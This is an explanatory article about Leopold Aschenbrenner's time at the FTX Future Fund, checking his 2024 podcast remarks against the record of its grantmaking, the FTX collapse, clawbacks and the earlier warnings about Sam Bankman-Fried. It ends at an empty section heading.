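# What Leopold Aschenbrenner later said about working at the FTX Future Fund

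## What was the FTX Future Fund, and what was Aschenbrenner's part in it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born writer and investor, best known for *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series about the arrival of advanced AI. For most of 2022 he worked at the Future Fund, a grantmaking foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November after Bankman-Fried misused billions of dollars of its customers' money, and the Future Fund closed too. Aschenbrenner's fullest known public account of the job came on 4 June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. About four minutes of the four-and-a-half-hour interview are about the Future Fund.

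Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15, according to a Fortune profile, and graduated top of his class in 2021, at 19. As a student, he researched economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, wrote a paper there with the economist Philip Trammell, and helped found Columbia's chapter of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some EA members take highly paid work to give the money away, which they call "earning to give". Many worry most about humanity's long-term future and what could cut it short, such as engineered pandemics or AI that people cannot control. His contacts in the movement led him to the Future Fund.

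After the collapse he joined an OpenAI team that worked on how to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner maintains that the real reason was a memo he wrote criticising the company's security, but OpenAI denies this. About two months after he was fired, he published the essays, gave the Patel interview and launched his hedge fund.

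### The money and the people

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic organisation. According to its launch post, he had decided at 20 to make as much money as he could and donate it, an approach known as earning to give, and had worked as a trader before founding FTX. The post named him as the main funder and credited "major contributions" from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all senior executives in his companies. The staff planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle distribute $1 billion.

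FTX had publicly committed at least 1% of its fee revenue to the foundation. But FTX Examiner (2024), the report of the bankruptcy court's independent examiner, traces the foundation's grants to various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own. Fortune describes the Future Fund's money as "essentially looted from account holders", but adds that there is no evidence that anyone who worked there knew this or did anything illegal.

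The team had four people at launch. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder. The others were Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the EA movement. Avital Balwit joined by the middle of the year. Only Beckstead has a title in the launch post, which mentions that the team had no specialist officer for any of its causes.

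Those causes included AI safety and biosecurity (work to prevent or contain pandemics and the misuse of biology), the familiar ones for an EA funder. They also included better institutions, relations between the great powers, the EA movement itself and economic growth, Aschenbrenner's old research subject. One reader commented under the launch post that economic growth was a slight departure for EA, which had generally preferred to work on specific catastrophic risks. The staff replied that they had "a more robust interest" in AI and biological risk but wanted to see what ideas people proposed.

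### Three ways of giving money away

The staff treated 2022 as an experiment in how to give away large sums, and they tried two new methods alongside an ordinary one.

The open call was the simplest. The staff published a list of projects they wanted to fund and took applications through a short form for three weeks, until 21 March. They received more than 1,700. The staff and their advisers answered most of them within about two weeks and funded 69, or 4%. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got $1.2 million to hire staff for work that included screening orders for synthetic DNA.

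Regranting meant giving outside individuals a budget from which they could recommend grants, so that five people did not have to find every good project themselves. The budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. By default, the staff approved what a regrantor recommended. They screened it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity policy full time. The staff approved it within a day, in time for him to choose it over an offer from a law firm.

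The programme started with about 20 regrantors and grew to more than 100 in April, plus a second group who could recommend grants but had no budget of their own. Regrantors' pay depended on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether the Future Fund later backed the same projects itself. The staff said they had no plans to publish the regrantors' names. By the summer, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

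Staff-led grants were everything that the team found and decided on its own, the way most foundations work.

The totals come from *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). Aschenbrenner's username on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is "leopold". The totals cover roughly the fund's first four months and include investments in companies as well as grants.

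| Channel | Number | Dollars | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | 60, for $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | 15, for $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | 1, for $5 million |
| All | 262 | about $132 million | 76, for $20 million |

(The dollar figures are rounded, which is why the AI column does not quite add up. Elsewhere in the same update the open call comes to $27 million.)

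Although the new methods produced most of the grants, most of the money went to staff-led ones. Five of these came to about $46 million, over a third of the total: $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which used it to make its own grants; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism; $10 million invested in the vaccine company HelixNano; $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship's scholarships for high-school students; and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and these totaled only $2 million.

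AI accounted for 29% of the grants and 15% of the dollars. The EA movement ($34 million) and biological risk ($30 million) received more money. The staff expected to grant about $25 million more soon after the update.

### What Aschenbrenner signed

None of these documents describes who did what on the team, so the clearest public evidence of Aschenbrenner's part is his name on the posts. The launch post lists him second on the team. He and Beckstead signed the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, which explained regranting to the public. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists him as that post's first author. His name is second of five on the June update.

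*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), posted on 23 September 2022, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million to people who could improve or overturn the foundation's assumptions about AI. Aschenbrenner's is again the second of five names on the post. It gave a 20% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any job a human can, by 2043. It also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI came by 2070, loss of control over it would kill everyone or drastically curtail humanity's future. An analysis that moved the second figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn its writer $500,000. A footnote attributes these probabilities to Beckstead personally and warns that they may not represent the team's views, so they may not be Aschenbrenner's.

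The competition was due to close on 23 December. The Future Fund did not last that long.

### The collapse and the letter

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that it would sell its own FTT. Customers rushed to get their money out and withdrew $6 billion in three days, according to California Insider's *FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*. FTX could not pay the rest and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

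The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. Some accounts date their announcement to the 11th, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported on Friday morning that they had left on Thursday. All five team members signed the letter, in this order: Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill.

In their short, careful letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the foundation. They said they did not yet have a full picture and were following the news online like everyone else. To the extent that FTX's leaders "may have engaged in deception or dishonesty", Aschenbrenner and his colleagues condemned that behavior "in the strongest possible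 terms". They did not directly accuse the leaders of deception, and they did not name Bankman-Fried.

They were more definite about the grants, writing that it looked likely the Future Fund would be unable to honour many it had already committed to. They apologised, gave an email address for grantees and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity, since they no longer worked there. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement saying it now seemed "very unlikely" that anyone would receive a prize.

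### What grantees then faced

Grantees were not going to receive any money they were still waiting for, and they might have to return money they had already received. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarised a Reuters report about researchers at leading universities who had lost funding that the Future Fund had promised them, and about others who were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

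The legal threat was a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the company paid out before it failed. The estate uses the money to repay the people the company owes, in this case mostly FTX's customers, and recipients who acted in good faith may still have to return what they received. US law lets an estate challenge certain transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed, so all of its grants fell within that period.

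The examiner's report, filed on 23 May 2024, has the best official figures on recovered donations. The estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations. They contacted over 300 non-profits that had together received more than $200 million, starting with the largest gifts. By early 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 of these non-profits without going to court. The figures cover donations by the whole FTX group, including the Future Fund, so they do not show how much the fund's own grantees paid back.

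The lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it brought in, but they named no threshold. Many of the Future Fund's grants were small, and *FTX Examiner Report*, an EA Forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal staff, warned that many people with grants under $50,000 had received clawback letters anyway.

The estate sued over one set of payments that involved Beckstead. Its complaint alleged that the FTX Foundation and Latona, a Bahamian company, had taken more than $71 million of mixed customer and company money to donate to and invest in life-science companies. It also alleged that Bankman-Fried, Beckstead and another foundation employee hoped to profit from the investments. The parties settled everything except the claims against Bankman-Fried, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The examiner's account of the case does not mention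 Aschenbrenner.

Most grantees had to wait until November 2024, when the estate's two-year deadline for filing claims passed. In an EA Forum post titled *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a user called Molly advised that recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate's lawyers would hire local counsel to pursue a small grant. Another commenter, now free to decide what to do with the money, had given all of it to GiveDirectly and to a fund for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell ranks highest.

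When Aschenbrenner spoke to Patel in June 2024, some of the people he had helped to fund still did not know whether they would keep the money. By then, a New York jury had convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. At the trial, which ended in November 2023, prosecutors presented evidence that customers' deposits had gone into the group's donations. The sentencing took place on 28 March 2024, less than ten weeks before Patel published the interview. The court rejected Bankman-Fried's argument that FTX's customers would not lose money, according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024). It sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, as reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*.

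## What did he say about the grantmaking, and does the record bear it out?

Almost two and a half hours into the interview, Patel asked Aschenbrenner what he had done after college. Aschenbrenner mentioned the Future Fund in his first sentence, and he called it "an incredibly exciting opportunity". He named no grantee, and the only grants he singled out were some he had objected to. Readers can check most of what he said because the staff wrote publicly about their work at the time and applicants replied in the comments.

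### A startup foundation

Aschenbrenner called the Future Fund "basically a startup foundation". He said the staff thought they could "give away billions of dollars" and "remake how philanthropy is done from first principles".

This is a fair account of what they hoped for, but by June they had granted and invested only about $132 million of the $1 billion they had thought possible for the year. They do not seem to have published a later total. They had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to spend by the autumn, but the regrantors had used less than a third of it by mid-June.

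The staff had more trouble finding projects than finding money. They wanted projects that could start small and grow until they were usefully spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Beckstead and colleagues reported that some applicants asked for that much at the start. The staff had also hoped to attract technology founders who were new to these problems, but most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked on them or belonged to EA. A commenter pointed out that the open call lasted only three weeks, which gave outsiders with full-time jobs little time to think of a project and plan it. If that is right, the speed that Aschenbrenner was proud of helped to keep newcomers away.

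"From first principles" is an exaggeration, because the fund's methods had precedents. In a study of new ways to fund science, the writer Nadia Asparouhova (2023) compared regranting to a venture capital practice: since 2009 the firm Sequoia had been giving well-connected "scouts" $100,000 each to invest in young companies. The Future Fund's staff cited Fast Grants as the inspiration for their short application process. The economist Tyler Cowen and two others had set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund urgent pandemic research, and it gave out $50 million that year with four part-time staff and 20 outside reviewers. More than half of the Future Fund's own money went out as ordinary staff-led grants. After FTX collapsed, Asparouhova still thought the fund's strategies were "innovative and worth learning from", but she had not assessed the grants themselves.

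Patel was impressed that so few people had been in charge of so much. "You, at 18, were on a team of four people", he told Aschenbrenner, who did not correct him. Aschenbrenner was 19 or 20 when the Future Fund opened, having graduated at 19 the year before. The team did have four people at the launch, before Balwit joined, though it also relied on its regrantors and over a dozen outside advisers. Patel was right that Aschenbrenner had an important job, at least according to Cowen, who wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) that he had been "a driving force behind this". Cowen was not a neutral observer, since he runs Emergent Ventures, which had given Aschenbrenner a grant.

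### "So quick and straightforward"

Aschenbrenner said academics used to a six-month process would send emails along the lines of "this is great. This is so quick and straightforward." He often found that if you encourage people a little and make the process easy, "you can get people to do great things".

He did not say who sent the emails, but most decisions came in days or weeks, so it is easy to believe that he got them. Asparouhova found that getting an answer from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, could take one to two years. The scientists she interviewed about rapid grants from a range of funders called the grants "transformational" and "delightful", and several said their research would not have happened otherwise.

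At least 20 researchers at leading universities also had Future Fund grants of over $100,000, according to a Reuters count relayed by CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site. Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge PhD student, later told Reuters that he had to drop out when his funding fell through. Even some rejected applicants liked the fund's approach. One of them, Peter Elam, wrote that "the fundamentals of this program are awesome" and hoped that other funders would copy it.

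Other people found it less straightforward. About 12% of the open-call applications took longer than two weeks, and a few applicants heard nothing until they followed up with the staff. Several university administrators commented under the launch post (FTX Future Fund, 2022) to ask for basic facts such as the foundation's full name and whether it was a registered charity. One at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that without proof of charitable status the university would have to charge its full overhead rate, but the Future Fund had said it would pay universities no more than 10% for overheads.

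By May 2022, people in EA were worrying publicly that the money was going out too fast. Nick Beckstead (2022) replied in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that some of them seemed to imagine a procedure of roughly "YOLO #sendit". He wrote that a staff member or regrantor recommended each grant, and a staff member screened it for legal, reputational and other risks. Technical experts reviewed it where needed, another staff member then had to endorse it, and someone gave an independent final sign-off. Two people read every application to the open call, and at least two more specialists read most of the successful ones.

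That is much more checking than the critics assumed. But regrants, almost two thirds of the total, got only the lighter screening. Beckstead also told a commenter that the staff estimated cost-effectiveness for only a minority of decisions. They tended to do it when they disagreed among themselves about a large grant, or about whether to fund an area at all.

The staff rejected more than 1,600 applications and gave almost none of those applicants a reason. Beckstead said that writing useful feedback would take too much of the team's time and that a badly worded reply could lead to a fight on Twitter or the threat of a lawsuit. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, did not see how a team that couldn't comment on thousands of applications could judge them well in two weeks. Both can be true up to a point, because many applications were plainly off topic and explaining a decision to a stranger takes longer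 than making it. But there were quicker ways to give feedback than a personal letter. John Maxwell said that interviewers at TripleByte, a company that interviewed job candidates, ticked boxes to generate an email of prewritten paragraphs for each candidate, and that this took about 30 extra seconds.

Rejecting applicants without explanation also did some damage. A commenter called Tee described established organisations whose backers wanted to know what the rejection implied about the quality of the organisations' work. The encouragement Aschenbrenner remembered went mostly to people who received grants, who made up 4% of applicants in the open call.

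It is much harder to say whether those people did "great things" with it. The main evaluation is the staff's own, from June, when most projects had barely begun. The staff were pleased with regranting and thought they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantors. They were less pleased with the open call, which had taken about twice as long as they hoped and produced less than half as much value for their time as their other work. They planned a systematic review of regranting in October and more thorough estimates of cost-effectiveness, but neither seems to have come out before the collapse.

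Parker Whitfill, a reader of the June update, had suggested a better test. The staff could score every application, fund those above a certain line, and a few years later compare the projects just above the line with those just below it. The two groups would have been about equally promising at the start, so most of any later difference would be due to the money. The collapse would have made even this comparison less reliable, since some projects above the line never received all the money they had been promised.

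After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's former employer, invited Future Fund grantees who had lost funding to apply if they worked in the areas it funded, and warned that it might turn down "a sizeable fraction" of them. It was raising its standards at the time, so a rejection would not have shown that the original grant was bad.

### "Our own thing"

Aschenbrenner twice distanced the Future Fund from FTX. He said Bankman-Fried had funded it, "but we were our own thing". He later added, "We were a separate entity and didn't work with the business."

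In practice this seems mostly right. The staff were based in the San Francisco Bay Area and gave applicants an address in Berkeley, while FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas. They ran their own application process and chose their own regrantors. The June update thanks "other folks at FTX", so they had some help from the company. The Future Fund was also part of the FTX Foundation, so "a separate entity" describes the foundation better than it does the team.

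The team had a separate office but still depended on Bankman-Fried financially, as the collapse showed. It is less clear how much say he had over individual grants. Beckstead did not mention Bankman-Fried in his list of steps, but also did not say who gave the final sign-off. Bankman-Fried wrote as if he were one of the team. He commented on Beckstead's post 19 minutes after it went up, agreed with all of it, and asked for feedback on any "specific grant we made", either through a form or by contacting him directly. He wrote "We chose the latter" about the decision not to explain rejections. A donor may say "we" out of pride or habit, so this does not show that he voted on grants. There is stronger evidence in Aschenbrenner's story about the biosecurity grants, in which Bankman-Fried had favourites and was unhappy when a member of staff objected to them.

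The fund's name also tied it to FTX. In May 2022 Peter Wildeford asked under Beckstead's post whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the name, because a scandal at the company could then hurt EA. Nobody from the Future Fund replied. After the collapse, another user noted that in September the question had ranked only eighth in popularity among the 16 main comments on the page.

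### The biosecurity grants

Aschenbrenner said that he and Bankman-Fried did not get along by the end. He had pointed out that some biosecurity grants "weren't cost effective", but Bankman-Fried liked them because they were "cool and flashy".

He did not name the grants, say when the argument took place, or make clear whether the Future Fund went ahead with them. By June the fund had made 30 grants and investments in biological risk, worth about $30 million, and he may have meant any of these or something later. Bankman-Fried does not seem to have given his side. In public, the staff were fairly satisfied with their biosecurity work. They wrote in the June update that it was the one area where the open call had turned up as many unfamiliar projects worth funding as they expected.

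A grant is cost-effective if it is expected to do more good per dollar than the alternatives. An impressive project can do a lot of good and still fail that test. For example, a hypothetical donor might be choosing between an airborne laboratory that can fly to an outbreak and a course that teaches clinic nurses to report unusual fevers.

| Invented project | Cost | Chance of success | Infections prevented if it succeeds | Expected infections prevented | Cost per infection prevented |
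|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying laboratory | $10 million | 10% | 200,000 | 20,000 | $500 |
| Nurses' course | $1 million | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 | $200 |

The laboratory is expected to prevent four times as many infections, but each infection prevented costs two and a half times as much. If the donor spent the $10 million on ten such courses instead, the courses would prevent 50,000 infections.

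That assumes there are ten equally good courses to fund. If there is only one, a donor with plenty of money left over could sensibly fund both the course and the laboratory. The Future Fund was closer to this position than most foundations, so Bankman-Fried might have had a reasonable defence. The ranking also depends on a guess about the laboratory's chance of success. If that chance is 30% rather than 10%, the laboratory prevents infections for about $167 each and beats the course. Funding work against pandemics that have never happened requires many such guesses, and two careful people can easily disagree about them. Aschenbrenner's more serious charge was that Bankman-Fried liked the grants for how they looked.

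According to Beckstead, the staff tended to write down rough numbers when they disagreed about a large grant. If they did so in this case, the numbers have not become public.

The FTX estate's lawsuit over life-science spending gives a similar picture of Bankman-Fried as a donor. Its lawyers alleged that the payments were "for Bankman-Fried's personal aggrandizement" (CoinDesk, 2023). They cited his remark about doing some biosecurity work for publicity and political reasons, and they quoted Beckstead to argue that the investments were ill-advised and poorly evaluated. The lawyers had a reason to make the spending look foolish, because a company that had given fair value for the money would have had a defence against returning it. Latona, the Bahamian company in the case, denied all the allegations, according to the online article *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*. Most of the money was for investments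 and other business deals rather than grants, and nothing publicly known connects it to the grants that Aschenbrenner objected to.

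## What did he say about the collapse and Bankman-Fried, and how sound is his lesson?

When Patel marvelled at four people being in charge of billions, Aschenbrenner replied, "That was sort of the heyday." Then in November 2022 Bankman-Fried turned out to be "a giant fraud", and "from one day to the next, the whole thing collapsed". Aschenbrenner said this was "devastating" for the people with money in FTX, and that grantees who had hoped to "do amazing projects" were "suddenly saddled with a giant problem". Finally, he said he had worked 70-hour weeks for almost a year to build the Future Fund with a tiny team, and now it was gone and people associated it with a fraud.

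This fits the record. "Almost a year" is longer than the Future Fund was open, but he was presumably counting the preparation before its launch. He did not explain the grantees' problem, which for many included the threat of a clawback. He also did not repeat the apology from his resignation letter.

Patel then asked whether there had been any early signs. In an answer of little more than a minute, Aschenbrenner said he had known that Bankman-Fried was "extremely risk-taking, narcissistic, and didn't tolerate disagreement well", but not that he was a fraud. Aschenbrenner had made allowances because he, like "people in general", tended to "give successful CEOs a pass". He now thinks "it's really worth paying attention to people's characters", including those of bosses and successful chief executives, because it "can save you a lot of pain down the line".

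### What he knew

Aschenbrenner said that if he had known about the fraud, he "would have never worked there". There is no good reason to doubt him. Fortune found no evidence that anyone at the Future Fund knew, and people much closer to FTX's money also missed the fraud.

Seven weeks earlier, the podcaster Spencer Greenberg had asked Will MacAskill much the same question in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024). MacAskill, a part-time, unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, had seen no sign of fraud either. He pointed out that FTX employees just outside the inner circle kept a lot of their own money on the exchange. The financial writer Michael Lewis, who had been following Bankman-Fried around for a book, also saw none.

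MacAskill's description of Bankman-Fried was close to Aschenbrenner's. He remembered Bankman-Fried as arrogant, overconfident and "bad at disagreement", which Bankman-Fried tended to treat as a "status battle". MacAskill also recalled two specific oddities. In mid-2022 Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned, though still about $100 million over the next year. That September MacAskill heard that FTX was raising money in the Middle East, and he asked Nishad Singh, its head of engineering, whether something was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, said no. Aschenbrenner mentioned neither episode and may not have known about them.

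Aschenbrenner and MacAskill were both speaking after the trial, when it was easy to remember the unpleasant things about Bankman-Fried and forget the rest. Aschenbrenner does not seem to have published any criticism of Bankman-Fried's character before the collapse. MacAskill thought that a discussion of his character in 2021 would have been "quite mixed", partly because Bankman-Fried could seem almost recklessly honest. Bankman-Fried told one interviewer that he might spend as much as a billion dollars to stop Donald Trump winning in 2024, and another that many crypto products were essentially Ponzi schemes. MacAskill took this for candour, which he now calls "a huge misjudgment".

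Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, though, because some people had written down their complaints about Bankman-Fried four years before FTX failed.

### The warnings of 2018

The fullest account of those complaints is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, from March 2023. Bankman-Fried had started Alameda Research in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and with money from EA donors. In April 2018, four of its executives met him in Berkeley and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four resigned, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

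Around the same time, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried, according to four people who knew of the conversations. They said that he was dishonest, had manoeuvred to own the whole company after promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. TIME's sources said that EA leaders played the warnings down as ordinary startup squabbles or as "he said-she said". Beckstead declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation.

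In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) remembered a management dispute. The people who left had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, handled conflict badly and always wanted to double down. MacAskill showed his account to several of them, who said it was accurate. But a commenter noticed that all the complaints he listed concerned competence, whereas TIME's sources had stressed ethics.

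No one has reported that Aschenbrenner, who was still a teenage student in 2018, heard these warnings at the time. But two of the three people TIME named as having received them, Beckstead and MacAskill, were later his colleagues at the Future Fund. Whether either of them told him is not publicly known. He knew more about Bankman-Fried's character than he told Patel if they did, and otherwise had to find out for himself what his boss had heard four years earlier.

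The people who gave the warnings did not predict the fraud, and could hardly have done so, because FTX did not exist until 2019, which is also when prosecutors say the fraud began. Because the warnings came earlier, they cannot be the product of hindsight, which makes them better evidence for Aschenbrenner's lesson.

### Why people gave him a pass

Aschenbrenner's explanation of why he overlooked all this is the best-supported part of his answer. One of the people who had left Alameda described almost the same reasoning in a private document, which MacAskill quoted with permission. Before the collapse, this person would have called Bankman-Fried miserable to work under, but "not obviously more so than other successful business people". The person reasoned that Bankman-Fried was "the one with the billions" and that "maybe this is how you have to be".

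The former employee thought this change of mind had been reasonable. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it had made a fortune. MacAskill was reassured when some of them traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or took its grants. A commenter objected that this was no evidence, because being on good terms with FTX gave people better access to its money.

More simply, making a fortune shows that someone can make money, but it is much weaker evidence that they are honest. The success that changed the critics' minds was also partly a result of the crime, because according to prosecutors Bankman-Fried had been using customers' money since 2019 to pay for Alameda's trading and his own investments.

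Well-known investors such as Sequoia had also backed FTX. MacAskill later realised that this should not have reassured him much, because a venture capital firm loses the same amount whether a company fails honestly or through fraud. Investors may also back founders again after fraud allegations. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 614 cases of alleged fraud at American startups with venture capital backing. It found that the founders involved went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had never faced such allegations.

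### How much can such traits tell you?

Suppose that 2% of successful founders are frauds, which is roughly what the evidence suggests. Dyck and colleagues found that fraud had been detected at 1.85% of venture-backed American companies that had raised at least $10 million. Ben West, who left Alameda in 2018, estimated in *YCombinator fraud rates* that 1–2% of companies worth over $100 million from the startup programme Y Combinator had faced serious allegations.

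Suppose also that the traits Aschenbrenner described are three times as common among frauds as among honest founders, say 60% against 20%. These percentages are invented. In a group of 1,000 founders, they would give:

| | With the traits | Without them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest founders | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| All | 208 | 792 | 1,000 |

Of the 208 founders with the traits, 12 (about 6%) are frauds. That share depends on the three-to-one ratio, so it would be the same if the traits were half as common in both groups.

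A 6% chance of fraud is a good reason to ask a donor for audited accounts, especially before promising his money to other people. It is far too low to justify accusing him, since 94% of the founders who fit the description are honest. Checking only the unpleasant founders would also miss the 8 of the 20 frauds who don't have the traits.

Greenberg guessed that some sets of traits might make a person five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud. At ten times the average risk, the chance would be 20%, so four out of five founders with those traits would not commit one. MacAskill agreed the multiplier was probably about right but doubted anyone could measure the traits well. He worried that a test strict enough to catch the frauds might also rule out most chief executives.

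Extreme risk-taking is a bad sign in a donor even if he is honest. Greenberg recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried basically said he would bet the whole world on slightly favourable odds. Someone who stakes everything he has on a 51% chance of doubling it, ten times in a row, has about one chance in 840 of having anything left. His fortune grows by about 22% on average, but only because that small chance comes with an enormous win. A foundation that depends on such a donor should worry about ordinary bankruptcy long before it thinks about fraud.

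### Character or controls?

MacAskill drew a different lesson from the same events. He had been reading *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that many of them were admired people who slid into crime without much thought, and that nobody around them pushed back. MacAskill now pays more attention to who oversees a person and what incentives that person has.

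Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Singh, the Future Fund's other named donors, also took part in the fraud, and they are MacAskill's best evidence. Some people had misgivings about Bankman-Fried, but MacAskill had heard none about the other three, and everyone who spoke to him about Singh's character described him as kind, thoughtful and honest. Anyone judging the four by character would have cleared three of them. It would have been more useful to know that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* quotes John J. Ray III, who took over the company in bankruptcy, as saying he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

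Research on startups also supports controls. Dyck and colleagues found that companies whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had or shared control. Facts about governance predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as facts about founders, such as age, gender, education and whether they had started a company before. But the researchers did not test narcissism or intolerance of disagreement, so their result does not count against Aschenbrenner.

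Greenberg thought that character and incentives each strengthen the other's effect, and that people can spot a bad actor better than chance, though he admitted that he might have forgotten his own wrong guesses. His view seems more plausible than treating character and incentives as competing explanations. A chief executive who can't stand disagreement is unlikely to appoint a board that will disagree with him. Alameda's early executives had clashed with Bankman-Fried over basic financial controls in 2018, and FTX still lacked them in 2022. Someone who noticed that Bankman-Fried reacted badly to criticism could then have asked who at FTX could overrule him.

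Another difficulty is that people can experience the same man quite differently. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, West (2023) thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games during them. But Bankman-Fried had let him warn job candidates not to join. When West quit after about three months, Alameda paid him for shares they had only discussed informally, which he considered at least as fair as most startups would have been. West concluded that relying on people to notice warning signs is "fragile". He would prefer checks that happen whether or not anyone is suspicious.

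That is better advice for a foundation, but Aschenbrenner was mostly talking about choosing whom to work for. A 20-year-old employee could not have audited FTX, but he could have noticed how Bankman-Fried treated people and decided to work somewhere else. Aschenbrenner's lesson is sound for someone in that position, though he did not say which traits should make a person leave or how bad they would have to be.

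### What he left out

Aschenbrenner did not say whether anyone at the Future Fund had looked into where its money came from. Charities commonly vet their large donors, and a commenter on MacAskill's post thought Beckstead had been the obvious person to do it. MacAskill told Greenberg that in civil or criminal financial cases, courts had found against about 10% of the billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth. One reader of the underlying analysis, *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories*, objected that it had no comparison group. A comparison group is needed to judge whether philanthropists are worse than other rich people, but a charity deciding whether to check a donor needs only the 10% figure.

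Vetting might not have uncovered the fraud. In March 2022 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. A commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated the yearly risk at 10% in November 2021, but he was thinking of hacks and bad investments. He cut his estimate to 5% in March 2022 and later lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. Still, by asking a few questions about FTX's board and finance staff, the Future Fund might have learned that nobody was in a position to stop Bankman-Fried.

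Aschenbrenner also said nothing about the Future Fund's heavy reliance on one donor. The fund could have asked for a large endowment at the start and promised no more than it held. That would have protected grantees if FTX had simply gone out of business. It would have protected them less if the money was stolen, because they might have had to give it back.

Aschenbrenner also left the EA movement out of his account. Its donors had helped to start Alameda, and its best-known advocate, MacAskill, had vouched for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" MacAskill has since written that he hates having helped to improve Bankman-Fried's reputation. The Future Fund presumably improved it too, by giving away so much of Bankman-Fried's money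 in public, but Aschenbrenner did not discuss this. Patel did not ask him about it, and asked next about OpenAI.

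## How were the remarks received, in 2024 and since?

Hardly anyone responded in public to what Aschenbrenner told Patel about FTX. People argued about the rest of the interview, especially his AI forecasts, and later about his hedge fund. Some brought up his old job at the Future Fund, but almost none mentioned what he had said about it.

The passage was easy to miss in such a long interview, and it contained little news, since a jury had already convicted Bankman-Fried.

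### The first reactions

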